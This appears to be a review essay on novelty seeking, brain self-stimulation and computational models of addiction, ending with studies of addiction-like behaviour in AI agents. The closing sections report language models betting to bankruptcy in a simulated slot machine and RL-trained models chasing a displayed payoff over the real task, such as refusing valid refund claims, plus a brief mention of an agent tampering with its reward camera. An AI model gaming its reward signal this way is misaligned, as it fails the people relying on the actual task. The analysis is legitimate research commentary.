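*Stimulus Complexity and Mouse Strain Drive Escalation of Operant Sensation Seeking* tested 91 mice of two strains for an hour a day over 26 days. Depending on the group, pressing the lever flashed lights, made the levers retract, did both, or did nothing. The mice could see, hear and feel the levers move. Lever pressing increased both within and across sessions, and the increase depended on the complexity of the stimulus and the strain of mouse. One would not expect this from a simple novelty bonus, which should fade as the stimulus becomes familiar. The stimulation may have been rewarding in itself, or more complex stimuli may have taken longer to become familiar.

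*Non-motor symptoms associated with progressive loss of dopaminergic neurons* reports that the mice don't need to be hungry or thirsty to learn the task, and that earlier studies found dopamine signalling affects performance. This is evidence that stimulation can act as a reward. It doesn't yet show that stimulation draws the mice away from other goals, because they have no other task to neglect and a bare experimental box offers few alternatives.

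### People in front of a noisy TV

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, gave people both a goal and a distraction. Participants saw an image with three disks below it, and clicking a disk took them to another image. There were 61 images, or states, connected in a way that participants had to discover:

- Six formed a path towards the goals.
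- Two were traps from which participants had to return to the start of the path.
- Fifty made up a random region with no rewards.
- Three were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

The entrance to the random region was at the fourth image on the path. Inside the region, one disk led back to the path and the other two always led to another random image, so staying there was like flicking through television channels.

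Participants knew what the goal images looked like and how much each was worth. They had to find a goal five times, and it could be the same one each time. The researchers set the probabilities so that everyone would almost certainly reach the same goal on every round. For each participant, they randomly set that goal's value at 2, 3 or 4 francs. After the first round, people in the 4-franc group had no financial reason to keep exploring, while those in the 2-franc group could hope to find a goal worth more.

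The analysis included 57 of the 63 participants, in groups of 21, 19 and 17. During the first search, they learned to avoid the traps but became more interested in the random region. Their share of time there rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second. In later rounds, people with a less valuable goal searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random region.

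The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. The evidence for no trend was moderate, as the data were 3.7 times as likely with no trend as with one. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region even after finding the best goal.

Most participants had learned how to get from the traps to the last image before the goals. When the researchers later asked them to draw the connections between images, at least 75% correctly drew each link on that path, and 30 of the 57 drew all of it.

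To find out what attracted people to the random region, the researchers fitted four learning models to the participants' choices. Three models each had a different intrinsic reward (novelty, surprise or information gain), and the fourth had none. The novelty model best predicted the choices of participants left out of the fitting, both overall and within each group. The information-gain model came second.

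In this model, novelty depends on how rare an image is, so it can last. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, define it as the negative logarithm of the share of past observations in which the image appeared. Suppose someone spends half of their time on the 50 random images and half on the eight others, divided equally within each set. Each random image makes up 1% of what they see, so its novelty is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. Each of the others makes up 6.25%, so its novelty is 2.8. This difference remains however long they continue, whereas a bonus that depends only on the number of visits would shrink towards 0 for every image.

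Xu and colleagues had already found, in an experiment with 12 people and no random region, that novelty explained exploration better than surprise or uncertainty. The images near the goal were the ones people had seen least, so seeking novelty led them towards it. They needed 118 clicks on average to first find the goal, compared with about 10,000 for someone clicking at random. Seeking novelty hindered people when the researchers added a source of endless variety.

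How far this counts as capture by stimulation depends on the group. People in the 2-franc group had been told that better goals existed, and for all they knew, the random region led to one. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that continuing to search was rational, but argue that this group explored the random region too much. The 4-franc group provides cleaner evidence, but people in it were less attracted to the region.

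The results may understate the effect in that group. The researchers excluded four people, three of them in the 4-franc group, for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions in the later rounds. They interpreted this as a lack of attention, but someone captured by the random images would also have taken far too many actions.

The random assignment shows that the value of the known goal affected how much people explored. The role of novelty is less certain, because it depends on which model fitted best. The researchers describe the models, which have about 30 parameters, as ways of summarising the data rather than theories of how people think. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

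### Do people with addictions seek more novelty?

If novelty acts as a reward, people who seek it most might be more prone to addiction. Some personality studies support this. Cloninger, Sigvardsson and Bohman (1988), in *Childhood personality predicts alcohol abuse in young adults*, followed 431 Swedish children from age 11 to 27. High novelty seeking and low avoidance of harm at age 11 were the strongest predictors of early alcohol abuse. These traits came before the drinking, so the drinking can't have caused them, but family background or another factor could have contributed to both the traits and the drinking.

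Ersche and colleagues (2010) compared people dependent on stimulants with their non-dependent siblings and with unrelated volunteers. The drug users scored higher than both other groups on sensation seeking, a taste for varied and intense experiences. Their siblings were more impulsive than the volunteers but did not score higher on sensation seeking. This suggests that sensation seeking is not part of the vulnerability that runs in families. It may result from drug use, or it may distinguish the siblings who try drugs from those who don't.

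*Distinct motivations to seek out information in healthy individuals and problem gamblers* (Cogliati Dezza, Noel and colleagues, 2021) found a difference in the opposite direction. It compared 40 problem gamblers with 22 people who had not gambled in the past year. In each of 162 games, participants drew cards worth points from three decks. The computer chose the deck for the first six draws. In half of the games, four of these draws came from one deck, two from another and none from the third. Participants then chose freely, and the researchers counted choosing the untouched deck as novelty seeking.

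The gamblers were less likely than the controls to choose the untouched deck and more likely to choose the deck they had drawn from twice. In a model fitted to everyone's choices, an untouched deck was worth about 12 extra points to the controls but only about 6 to the gamblers. The gamblers also scored higher on a second motive in the model, which the researchers call a desire for knowledge. However, this part of the model adds value to a deck every time the person draws from it, so the higher score could equally well reflect a preference for familiar decks.

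The gamblers' approach did not hurt their earnings, which were about the same as the other group's. Simulations showed that the game had two good strategies, and each group was close to one of them.

Cogliati Dezza and colleagues discuss whether the difference came before or after the gambling. People who seldom try new things may be more likely to get stuck in a routine such as gambling, even when they lose money. Alternatively, gambling may take over the dopamine system and reduce the influence of novelty. Their study is correlational and compares the groups at a single time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

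The choice of task may explain much of the apparent conflict with the personality studies. The untouched deck looked and sounded like the others and differed only in that its payoffs were unknown, so choosing it provided no unusual stimulation. Questionnaires cover interests such as thrills, travel and wild parties, and a widely used sensation-seeking scale includes questions about drugs, which makes a correlation with drug use partly circular. Someone could enjoy the lights and noise of a casino while always playing the same machine. To find out whether such people are common, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of test, ideally before and after they start gambling.

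### Stimulation that comes with winning

Slot machines play music and flash lights when someone wins. Barrus and Winstanley (2016), in *Dopamine D3 Receptors Modulate the Ability of Win-Paired Cues to Increase Risky Choice in a Rat Gambling Task*, tested whether such effects change decisions. Thirty-two rats chose among four options that differed in how many sugar pellets they paid, how often they paid, and how long the rat had to wait after a loss. The options with the largest wins earned less overall because their penalties were longer and more frequent. Some of the rats also saw lights and heard sounds when they won. These rats chose the risky options more often, although the odds and payoffs were the same. In these rats, but not the others, a drug that activates the D3 dopamine receptor further increased risky choices, and a drug that blocks it reduced them.

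The evidence in people is mixed. In *Win-Concurrent Sensory Cues Can Promote Riskier Choice*, Cherkasova and colleagues (2018) had 131 healthy volunteers each do two gambling tasks, one with sights and sounds added to wins and one without. These cues made no difference in a task where people had to learn the odds from experience. In a lottery task that displayed the odds, the cues led people to make riskier choices and spend less time looking at the probabilities. Because these were experiments, they provide causal evidence that sensory effects can alter choices, but not that they cause addiction.

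In *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice*, Winstanley's group found that lights and sounds at random times did not increase risk taking in rats. When the lights and sounds accompanied only losses, the rats made better choices. If the rats were simply seeking stimulation as an extra reward, they should have been more attracted to the options with frequent losses. Instead, the lights and sounds seem to have changed how the rats learned from wins and losses.

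Social media offers approval from other people, among other kinds of stimulation. Lindström and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. The timing of the posts fitted a model in which people learn how many likes to expect and post more often when likes are plentiful. This evidence is correlational, and someone with exciting news might both post more and receive more likes. To address this, the researchers ran an online experiment in which they controlled how many likes 176 participants received. Participants posted sooner when they received more likes.

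This study is about posting, whereas most worries about capture by stimulation are about scrolling. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the random images in their experiment to an endless feed of videos, which people keep watching although they know of more rewarding things to do. This is only an analogy, because the experiment didn't involve social media. A feed also differs from a noisy TV because software usually selects the videos to suit the viewer. Someone who keeps scrolling may be attracted by novelty, or may have good reason to expect to like the next video.

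## Addiction as a captured learning signal

Casino lights and sounds reach the dopamine system through the senses, while an electrode or a drug can act on it directly, much as an artificial agent might tamper with its own reward channel. The electrode experiments that gave wireheading its name also helped lead to the theory that addictive drugs capture the signal an animal learns from.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

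In the early 1950s, James Olds was giving a rat quarter-second shocks through an electrode in its brain while it explored an open area. He noticed that it kept returning to where it had last been shocked, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). He and Peter Milner then reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) that rats would work for the shocks.

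In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats could press a pedal to stimulate their brains for up to half a second at a time. With the current off, they pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, they pressed at least 200 times an hour at rewarding sites, and up to 7,000 times at one site in the midbrain. To check that this wasn't just a compulsion developed in a small box, Olds also made hungry rats run through a maze for the stimulation. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. They hadn't yet been stimulated on the day of each first run, so they must have remembered where to get the stimulation.

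In Olds's experiments, how much a rat stimulated itself depended heavily on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept before starting again. Another, with an electrode in the forebrain, pressed about 1,000 times in a one-hour session but only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, rats sought stimulation at 36, avoided it at 11, and showed no clear effect at the other 29. Popular accounts instead describe a rat that never stops. A teaching page from ENS Lyon, for example, describes one that stimulates itself constantly and no longer takes the time to eat.

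The story that rats starve themselves for brain stimulation has some basis. Routtenberg and Lindy reported in 1965 that some rats starved when they had only an hour a day to choose between food and stimulation. Olds also found that well-fed rats would cross a more painful electrified grid for stimulation than rats unfed for 24 hours would cross for food. But the rats made these choices under particular conditions, and the choices don't show that they felt intense pleasure.

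### Stimulating only dopamine neurons

An electrode activates many kinds of cell around its tip. Optogenetics, developed in the 2000s, lets researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and switch them on with a laser. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues found in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013) that mice readily pressed a lever to activate their dopamine neurons. Unlike mice working for food, they did not slow down as they received more stimulation.

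External stimulation still matters in these experiments. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (Wolff and Saunders, 2024), rats could poke their noses into a hole to receive one second of laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Some of the rats also saw a light and heard a tone, and they poked far more often than rats that received the laser alone. The difference appeared within ten minutes of the first session. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, showed little interest in the light and tone.

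In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) tested whether stimulating dopamine neurons can lead to something like addiction. They trained mice for 12 days to press a lever that stimulated these neurons. Each session ended after two hours or 80 stimulations, and the mice soon reached 80 in less than an hour. A month after the last session, the mice still pressed the lever many times, even though it now produced only the cue light.

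Other mice then went through four sessions in which every third stimulation came with an electric shock to the feet. The shock was strong enough to completely stop mice from pressing for sugar. Some mice cut their self-stimulation by more than 80%, others cut it by less than 20%, and only one was in between. When the researchers repeated the test with cocaine, five mice persisted and 17 stopped.

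*The transition to compulsion in addiction* (Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt, 2020) reports that about half of animals persist with dopamine stimulation, compared with about 20% of rats that take cocaine. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 of 38 mice persisted with dopamine stimulation in one experiment, as did 30% to 50% in later groups.

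The mice that persisted did not seem to want the stimulation more or feel less pain than the others. When Yang and colleagues kept raising the number of pokes needed for each stimulation, both groups gave up at about the same point. Both also reacted equally quickly to a hot plate. But the persistent mice had poked more during training, so the groups already differed before the shocks began.

Activity in other brain areas can affect whether a mouse persists. When Yang and colleagues suppressed activity in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in detecting threats, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20. Earlier, Pascoli's *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018) found that persistent mice had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum. Strengthening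 these connections made other mice persist, and weakening them had the opposite effect.

These experiments show that, even without any drug, activating dopamine neurons can lead some mice to accept punishment. But they are a narrow model of addiction, because the punishment was a brief shock on a few days and the mice had no other reward to choose.

### Redish's model

Learning from prediction errors normally stops when the prediction is right. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), David Redish proposed that addictive drugs prevent this. Cocaine, for example, raises dopamine through its chemical action, whether or not the user expected the drug. If dopamine carries the temporal-difference error, the brain registers every dose as better than expected.

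Redish added a term D for this surge:

δ = max{ γ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D }

Here R is the drug's ordinary reward, and γ discounts what comes one step later. The "max" means that the error cannot fall below D, however high the current state's value is. For natural rewards, D is 0, and Redish used the ordinary temporal-difference formula.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, γ is 1 and nothing follows the reward. For a natural reward of 1, the error is 1 − V, so it shrinks as V approaches 1. For a drug with an R of 0 and a D of 1, the error is always 1, so each use adds 0.1 to V. The last column uses the values from Redish's simulations, an R of 1 and a D of 0.025, with the same learning rate.

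| Number of uses | Natural reward (R = 1) | Drug (R = 0, D = 1) | Drug (R = 1, D = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100 | 3.41 |

The last column is more realistic. The drug starts out about as attractive as an ordinary reward, but its value keeps rising slowly long after the value of the ordinary reward has settled. The user becomes addicted even though the drug never becomes more rewarding.

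The agent can still choose an alternative if it is good enough. Redish used this to explain why people addicted to cocaine choose it less often when researchers offer them more money instead, and why vouchers help some people in treatment. The model predicts that vouchers will work best early on and that experienced users will respond less to price. In the simulations, raising the cost reduced drug choices about half as steeply as it reduced choices of natural rewards.

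Addiction in Redish's model resembles reward tampering because in both, the learning signal rises for a reason unrelated to any benefit. But the drug corrupts the prediction error, while an agent that covers its camera corrupts the reward. A false reward stops producing errors once the agent expects it, so the agent's values stay finite, although it may still prefer the false reward to its task.

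### Blocking and other tests

In the university lecture *Examples of Reinforcement Learning Models applied to Computational Psychiatry*, Seriès reports that experiments have confirmed the model's prediction that drug use becomes less sensitive to cost. There is also some evidence for its prediction that drug use becomes less sensitive to other rewards.

The model also predicts that trained animals will have a burst of dopamine when they receive the drug, as well as the usual one at the cue. Phillips and colleagues had already found both bursts in rats taking cocaine. A later study by Aragona and colleagues found the two bursts in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, so they may not be a single signal moving in the way the model describes.

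The prediction about blocking was harder to confirm. In blocking, a first cue already predicts the reward, so there is no error from which to learn about a second cue. With cocaine there should always be an error, so Redish predicted that animals would learn about the second cue anyway. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in rats in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking still occurred. With nicotine, *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* (Jaffe and colleagues, 2014) reported that blocking was missing only in the animals that responded most to the drug.

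A defender of the model could reply that D is small. If D is 0.025 and the learning rate is 0.1, the second cue gains only 0.0025 per trial. After 20 trials, its value would be 0.05, compared with about 0.5 if the animal had learned about both cues together from the start. A blocking experiment could easily miss such a small effect.

That reply doesn't work for a later test, reported in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010). Rats learned to press a lever for a high dose of cocaine, which was then reduced. Suppose R falls from 1 to 0.5 after the lever's value has reached 1. An ordinary learner has an error of −0.5 and lowers its estimate. In Redish's model, the error is still D, so the value should keep rising however small D is. According to Seriès, the results did not support the model, although she suggests it might still hold for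 a subset of animals.

One could fix this by removing the lower limit on the error, which both makes the value grow forever and prevents animals from learning that a dose has shrunk. D would then simply be added to the error, and the value would stop rising at R + D, as it would for any larger natural reward. But the model would no longer explain why drugs in particular become compulsive.

### Errors that persist without a drug

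Gambling is a problem for the model even if its predictions about cocaine are right. The review *Disordered gambling* points out that the model seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction, because only a drug adds D. Seriès raises the same problem for fatty foods. She also notes that alcohol depends less than stimulants do on the model's dopamine pathway.

*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) proposes how the error could persist without any chemical effect on dopamine. A successor representation describes a state by where the agent is likely to go next. In the simulations, an agent formed a simplified successor representation while it always gave in to temptation, and kept that representation after the agent began to resist sometimes. The old representation could no longer fit the true values, so reaching the goal kept producing a large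 positive error. The mechanism could in principle apply to gambling, but it assumes that the representation stays fixed.

Drugs might also distort learning by weakening the effect of losses. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* (2018) found that cocaine and amphetamine reduced how much animals learned from losses but not from wins. For example, suppose a bet wins 8 with a probability of 10% and otherwise loses 1, so that it loses 0.1 on average. Someone who learns equally from wins and losses will come to value the bet at about −0.1. If losses have only half as much effect on learning, the estimated value will settle around +0.64, and the bet will look worthwhile. Unlike Redish's model, this explanation doesn't require a value that grows without limit.

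### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory, proposed in 1993, separates "wanting", the incentive salience of a cue, from "liking", the pleasure of an outcome. They argue that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system behind wanting lastingly more reactive in vulnerable people. A cue such as a pipe or a particular street may then trigger strong wanting in someone who no longer enjoys the drug much, or who intends to quit.

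Berridge and Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine left in the striatum still licked their lips at sweet tastes but would not seek out food. This suggests that dopamine matters more for wanting than for liking.

Redish thought his model could accommodate the theory, because the value of a state guides choices and is therefore closer to wanting than to liking. But in his model, an animal has to learn a new value through experience, while the theory allows wanting to change immediately. In a 2013 experiment by Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water and turned away from the lever. When the researchers later made them short of salt, the rats approached the lever as soon as they saw it, before tasting the water again.

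Zhang and colleagues (2009) modelled this by multiplying the learned reward by a factor, κ, that depends on the animal's current state. If a cue is worth 1 when κ is 1, it is worth 3 as soon as κ rises to 3. Sensitisation by drugs would similarly raise κ. However, an animal that plans by imagining the taste of salt could also have revalued the cue immediately, so the experiment doesn't prove that the brain has a separate wanting signal.

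Sensitisation is less certain in human drug users. Boileau and colleagues (2006) gave ten healthy men three doses of amphetamine and found that a further dose released more dopamine than the first, both two weeks and a year later. But brain scans usually show stimulants releasing less dopamine in people addicted to cocaine than in other people. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), Robinson and Berridge still defend the theory and extend it to behaviours such as gambling. Part of their reply to the scan results is that sensitisation often appears only in places where people expect the drug, and a scanner is very different from those places.

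Another difficulty is that the effect of setting differs between drugs. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews evidence that both rats and people respond more favourably to heroin at home and to cocaine away from home. It argues that theories in which all drugs reward their users through dopamine alone cannot explain this.

### A set point that moves

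People often take drugs to stop feeling bad. According to the older opponent-process theory, summarised in *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts*, an unpleasant response follows when a pleasant stimulus ends. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati et al., 2017) combines a related idea with reinforcement learning. In its model, the body tries to keep some internal quantity at a set point, and an action is rewarding if it brings the quantity closer to that point. Cocaine raises the quantity quickly, but regular use slowly raises the set point.

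In a simple version, the need is the squared distance from the set point, and the reward is the reduction in need. Suppose the set point is 10, the current level is 6 and each dose adds 2. The first dose reduces the need from 16 to 4, for a reward of 12. The second reduces it to 0, for a reward of 4, and a third would overshoot and have a reward of −4. The user gets the most total reward by stopping after two. If long use raises the set point to 14, the first four doses have rewards of 28, 20, 12 and 4, and the user gets the most by stopping after four.

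This explains why animals space out their doses, which Redish lists among the things his model leaves out. It also explains escalation. Lüscher and colleagues describe how animals gradually take more cocaine if their daily sessions are long but not if they are short, and how long-term use may raise the set point for reward. The same regulation may occur without a drug. The mice that Pascoli and colleagues trained changed how often they pressed depending on how many bursts of dopamine activity each press produced.

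However, Lüscher and colleagues conclude that escalation does not predict compulsive drug taking and is not necessary for it. An animal can take more because it needs more and still stop when the consequences get worse. A high enough set point would make the animal tolerate worse consequences, but it would not explain why only some animals with the same access to a drug tolerate them.

### Gambling as a side effect

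Some people develop compulsive behaviour after taking dopamine agonists, drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors. Doctors often prescribe them for Parkinson's disease, in which many dopamine neurons die. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients for problem gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one of these in 17% of patients taking an agonist and 7% of those not taking one.

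Patients were not assigned to treatments at random, and doctors tend to give agonists to younger people, who are at higher risk anyway. But other evidence suggests that the agonists cause these problems. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients and estimated that about half of those who took an agonist developed such a problem within five years, compared with 12% of those who never did. The problems gradually resolved in patients who stopped taking the agonist. Cornelius and colleagues (2010) found similar behaviour in people taking agonists for restless legs syndrome, so it can occur without the loss of dopamine neurons seen in Parkinson's disease.

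Redish's model doesn't easily explain these cases. If the medicine added a surge to the prediction error, patients should come to crave the tablets, and since a tablet acts for hours, the model doesn't explain why the extra value would go to a slot machine. Weaker learning from losses is a better explanation. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) found that people with Parkinson's disease learned better from good outcomes when taking dopamine medication and better from bad outcomes when off it. Constantly stimulated receptors may not register the dips in dopamine that normally follow a loss.

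This fits gambling well but binge eating less well, because food rarely disappoints the way a losing bet does. Incentive sensitisation can explain both, since stronger wanting could attach to any cue that already attracts the person. But that makes it compatible with almost any behaviour, and it doesn't predict which one a patient will develop. Some people also improve quickly after stopping the medicine, which suggests a direct effect on wanting rather than the lasting change that the theory attributes to drug use. The homeostatic account explains little here unless agonists also shift a set point, and there is no clear evidence that they do.

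### Which account explains which facts

The table compares the three accounts in their standard forms. "Partly" means that the account needs an extra assumption.

| Observation | Redish's model | Incentive sensitisation | Homeostatic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want a drug more without enjoying it more | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Animals space their doses | No | No | Yes |
| Cocaine use escalates with long sessions | Partly | Partly | Yes |
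| Cues prompt drug seeking after long abstinence | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Animals learn that a cocaine dose has shrunk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dopamine agonists can lead to gambling | No | Yes | No |

The accounts are compatible, since a drug could weaken learning from bad outcomes, make cues more attractive and raise a set point. Different drugs might do these things to different degrees. Lüscher and colleagues similarly think that two explanations of compulsion could both be right. The optogenetic experiments suggest that an animal persists because it pursues the goal too strongly, while studies of drug seeking often suggest a habit that continues regardless of the goal. They think the first may apply more to taking a drug that is at hand, and the second to the long search for it.

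None of the accounts explains why most people who try a drug don't become addicted. Each describes what repeated exposure does to the brain, but in the 2018 study only some of the mice accepted the shocks, even though all had the same kind of exposure and, according to the Swiss research network NCCR Synapsy, were genetically identical. The researchers could switch the compulsion on and off by changing a single connection, but did not find out why that connection had become stronger in only some of the mice.

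## Addiction-like behaviour in artificial agents

Redish's model was meant to explain drug use in people and animals, but it is a version of temporal-difference learning, so a programmer could also build it into an artificial agent. Several research groups have since reported something like addiction in software. They use "addiction" for quite different behaviours, including favouring quick rewards, habitually raising bets after a loss and strongly preferring certain images.

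### A drug in the game of Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir started from Redish's model and used the game Snake, in which the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. Each seed the snake eats earns points and makes it one square longer, and the game ends when it runs into a wall or its own body. The researchers added a "drug" that earned k times as many points as a seed but made the snake u squares longer.

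They called a choice addictive if eating the drug left the snake with worse prospects than eating a seed, and the agent still gave the drug a higher value:

V(after drug) < V(after seed)

kr + γV(after drug) > r + γV(after seed)

Here r is the number of points for a seed. From these conditions, the researchers derived two requirements for the game's settings. One is that k must be smaller than u, so that the drug earns fewer points than seeds for each square it adds. The other is that the drug's extra points must outweigh anything the snake could lose later:

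(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

The right-hand side is the number of squares on the board minus the snake's starting length, which is the number of seeds it would take to fill the board.

The researchers' board had 64 squares, the snake started with a length of 4, and γ was 0.9, so the right-hand side is 60 and k would have to be more than 55. Since a seed was worth 20 points, a single drug would be worth over 1,100, while a perfect game with only seeds would earn 1,200. Almost no agent plays a perfect game, so eating such a drug would usually be a good decision.

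The drugs in the experiments were much weaker:

| Food | Points | Squares added | Points per square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Drug with no effect (k = 0, u = 0) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Weak drug (k = 1.5, u = 4) | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Strong drug (k = 6, u = 8) | 120 | 8 | 15 |

Behzadan and colleagues chose the strong drug to meet both requirements, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6, far below 60. Agents could still become addicted by the researchers' definition, because the formula's condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the experiment doesn't test the formula.

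The agents used Q-learning, a kind of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. The researchers trained agents 20 times with each drug. Agents whose drug had no effect scored highest, and they were still improving when the others had levelled off. Agents given either active drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

The lower scores are weak evidence of addiction. An active drug makes the snake longer even if the agent eats it by accident, and a longer snake is harder to steer. The researchers could have separated this effect from the attraction of the points by including a drug that lengthened the snake but earned no points. Behzadan and colleagues also suggest that the agents may have settled on a mediocre strategy that more exploration would have improved.

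The drug also lacks the main feature of Redish's model, a surge in prediction error that learning can't cancel. It earns a fixed number of points, which the agent can learn to predict. If the agents did favour quick rewards, discounting is a simpler explanation. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a seed 20 steps away is worth only 12% of a seed the snake can eat now, but the researchers judged the agents by their total score.

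### Language models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six language models played a simulated slot machine. A model started each game with $100 and decided in each round whether to bet or stop. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it returned 90 cents per dollar on average, and the best strategy was not to play. In half of the games the stake was always $10, and in the other half the model could choose any stake from $5 to $100.

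The researchers call behaviour "addiction-like" when it matches clinical signs of problem gambling, such as losing control of bet size, chasing losses and raising one's goals during play. They say they are not claiming that the models feel craving or withdrawal.

Each model played 1,600 games with each kind of stake. The last column gives the total amount bet divided by the number of rounds.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stake | Bankrupt, chosen stake | Rounds, fixed stake | Rounds, chosen stake | Average chosen stake |
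|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $45 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $18 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $24 |

The models went bankrupt in different ways. Gemini made a few large bets, while LLaMA and Claude made smaller ones for much longer.

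This comparison exaggerates the effect of choice, because a player with $100 has to lose at least ten $10 bets to go bankrupt, and the models usually stopped before the tenth round. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test with three of the models, in which both groups had the same maximum stake of $10, $30, $50 or $70. One group always bet the maximum, and the other could bet any amount up to it. The group that could choose its bets went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points. The prompts in this test gave both the odds and the payout, so the models could work out that they should stop.

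An experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B tested which part of the choice mattered:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The stake is always $70 | 2% |
| The model picks one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new stake each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Nearly all of the increase in bankruptcies came from letting the model change its stake after each round. The model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Longer play therefore probably explains much of the increase, since anyone who keeps playing a losing game is likely to run out of money. When the researchers repeated the comparison, being able to change the stake raised bankruptcies from 6% to 82% for LLaMA but only from 1% to 15% for Gemma. LLaMA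 placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-stake games, so being able to choose the stake also affected whether it started gambling.

The evidence that the models chased their losses is less clear. When a model could choose its stake, the share of its balance that it bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. These averages count decreases as zero, so even random betting would produce an increase. A model that picked $10 or $20 at random would double its stake a quarter of the time, which would appear as an average increase of 25% even if its balance stayed the same. Part of the gap between 58% and 28% must come from the balance, which shrinks after a loss and grows after a win. With a fixed stake, the share still rose by 10% after a loss because the balance had shrunk.

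Lee and colleagues also tested models in an investment game with a safe exit and three gambles that lose money on average. Telling models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The share of games in which a model raised its target during play went from 11–17% to about 49%, or from about zero to 25–37% counting only targets the model stated outright. Telling models to maximise their reward had no such effect. The increase in bankruptcies came mainly from the four commercial models. In the other two models combined, it was small enough to be due to chance.

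For LLaMA and Gemma, the researchers also calculated how each model's internal activity differed between bold and cautious bets, after allowing for its balance and the round. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it was deciding made it bet more, and removing it made it bet less. The models therefore have an internal state that affects how much they bet, but we can't tell from this whether it resembles an urge to gamble.

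The models were not trained on these games and received no reward for their bets, so the slot machine could not have reinforced their betting. They may instead have been imitating gamblers. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding an example game to the prompt in which the player kept raising the stakes. The example increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so they concluded that imitation explains little of the effect. But this test only covers copying an example in the prompt, not imitating the many human descriptions of gambling in the models' training data.

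A simple instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen stakes in every model that showed such a gap. Many people with a gambling problem already know that they are losing money, and telling them to maximise their winnings would probably not help much. All six models are small or, by late 2026, several generations old, so the results may not apply to current models.

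### Models that follow a displayed payoff

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in MoneyWorld, a set of artificial tasks in which a model can see a measure of its own payoff, such as a balance or score. After training, the models pursued the displayed payoff in new kinds of task, even when this meant failing at the actual task. Che and Wu call this "reward-channel addiction". Models that had never seen the display during training remained honest.

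The researchers also changed which actions earned points on the display, and the models switched to those actions. This helps rule out that they had simply learned a few bad habits. Suppose an agent that handles refunds is shown that it will earn 5 points for refusing a valid claim and 0 for granting it. If the agent refuses, it may have learned to be stingy or to follow the points. Swapping the numbers would separate these explanations, because only an agent that follows the points would start granting valid claims.

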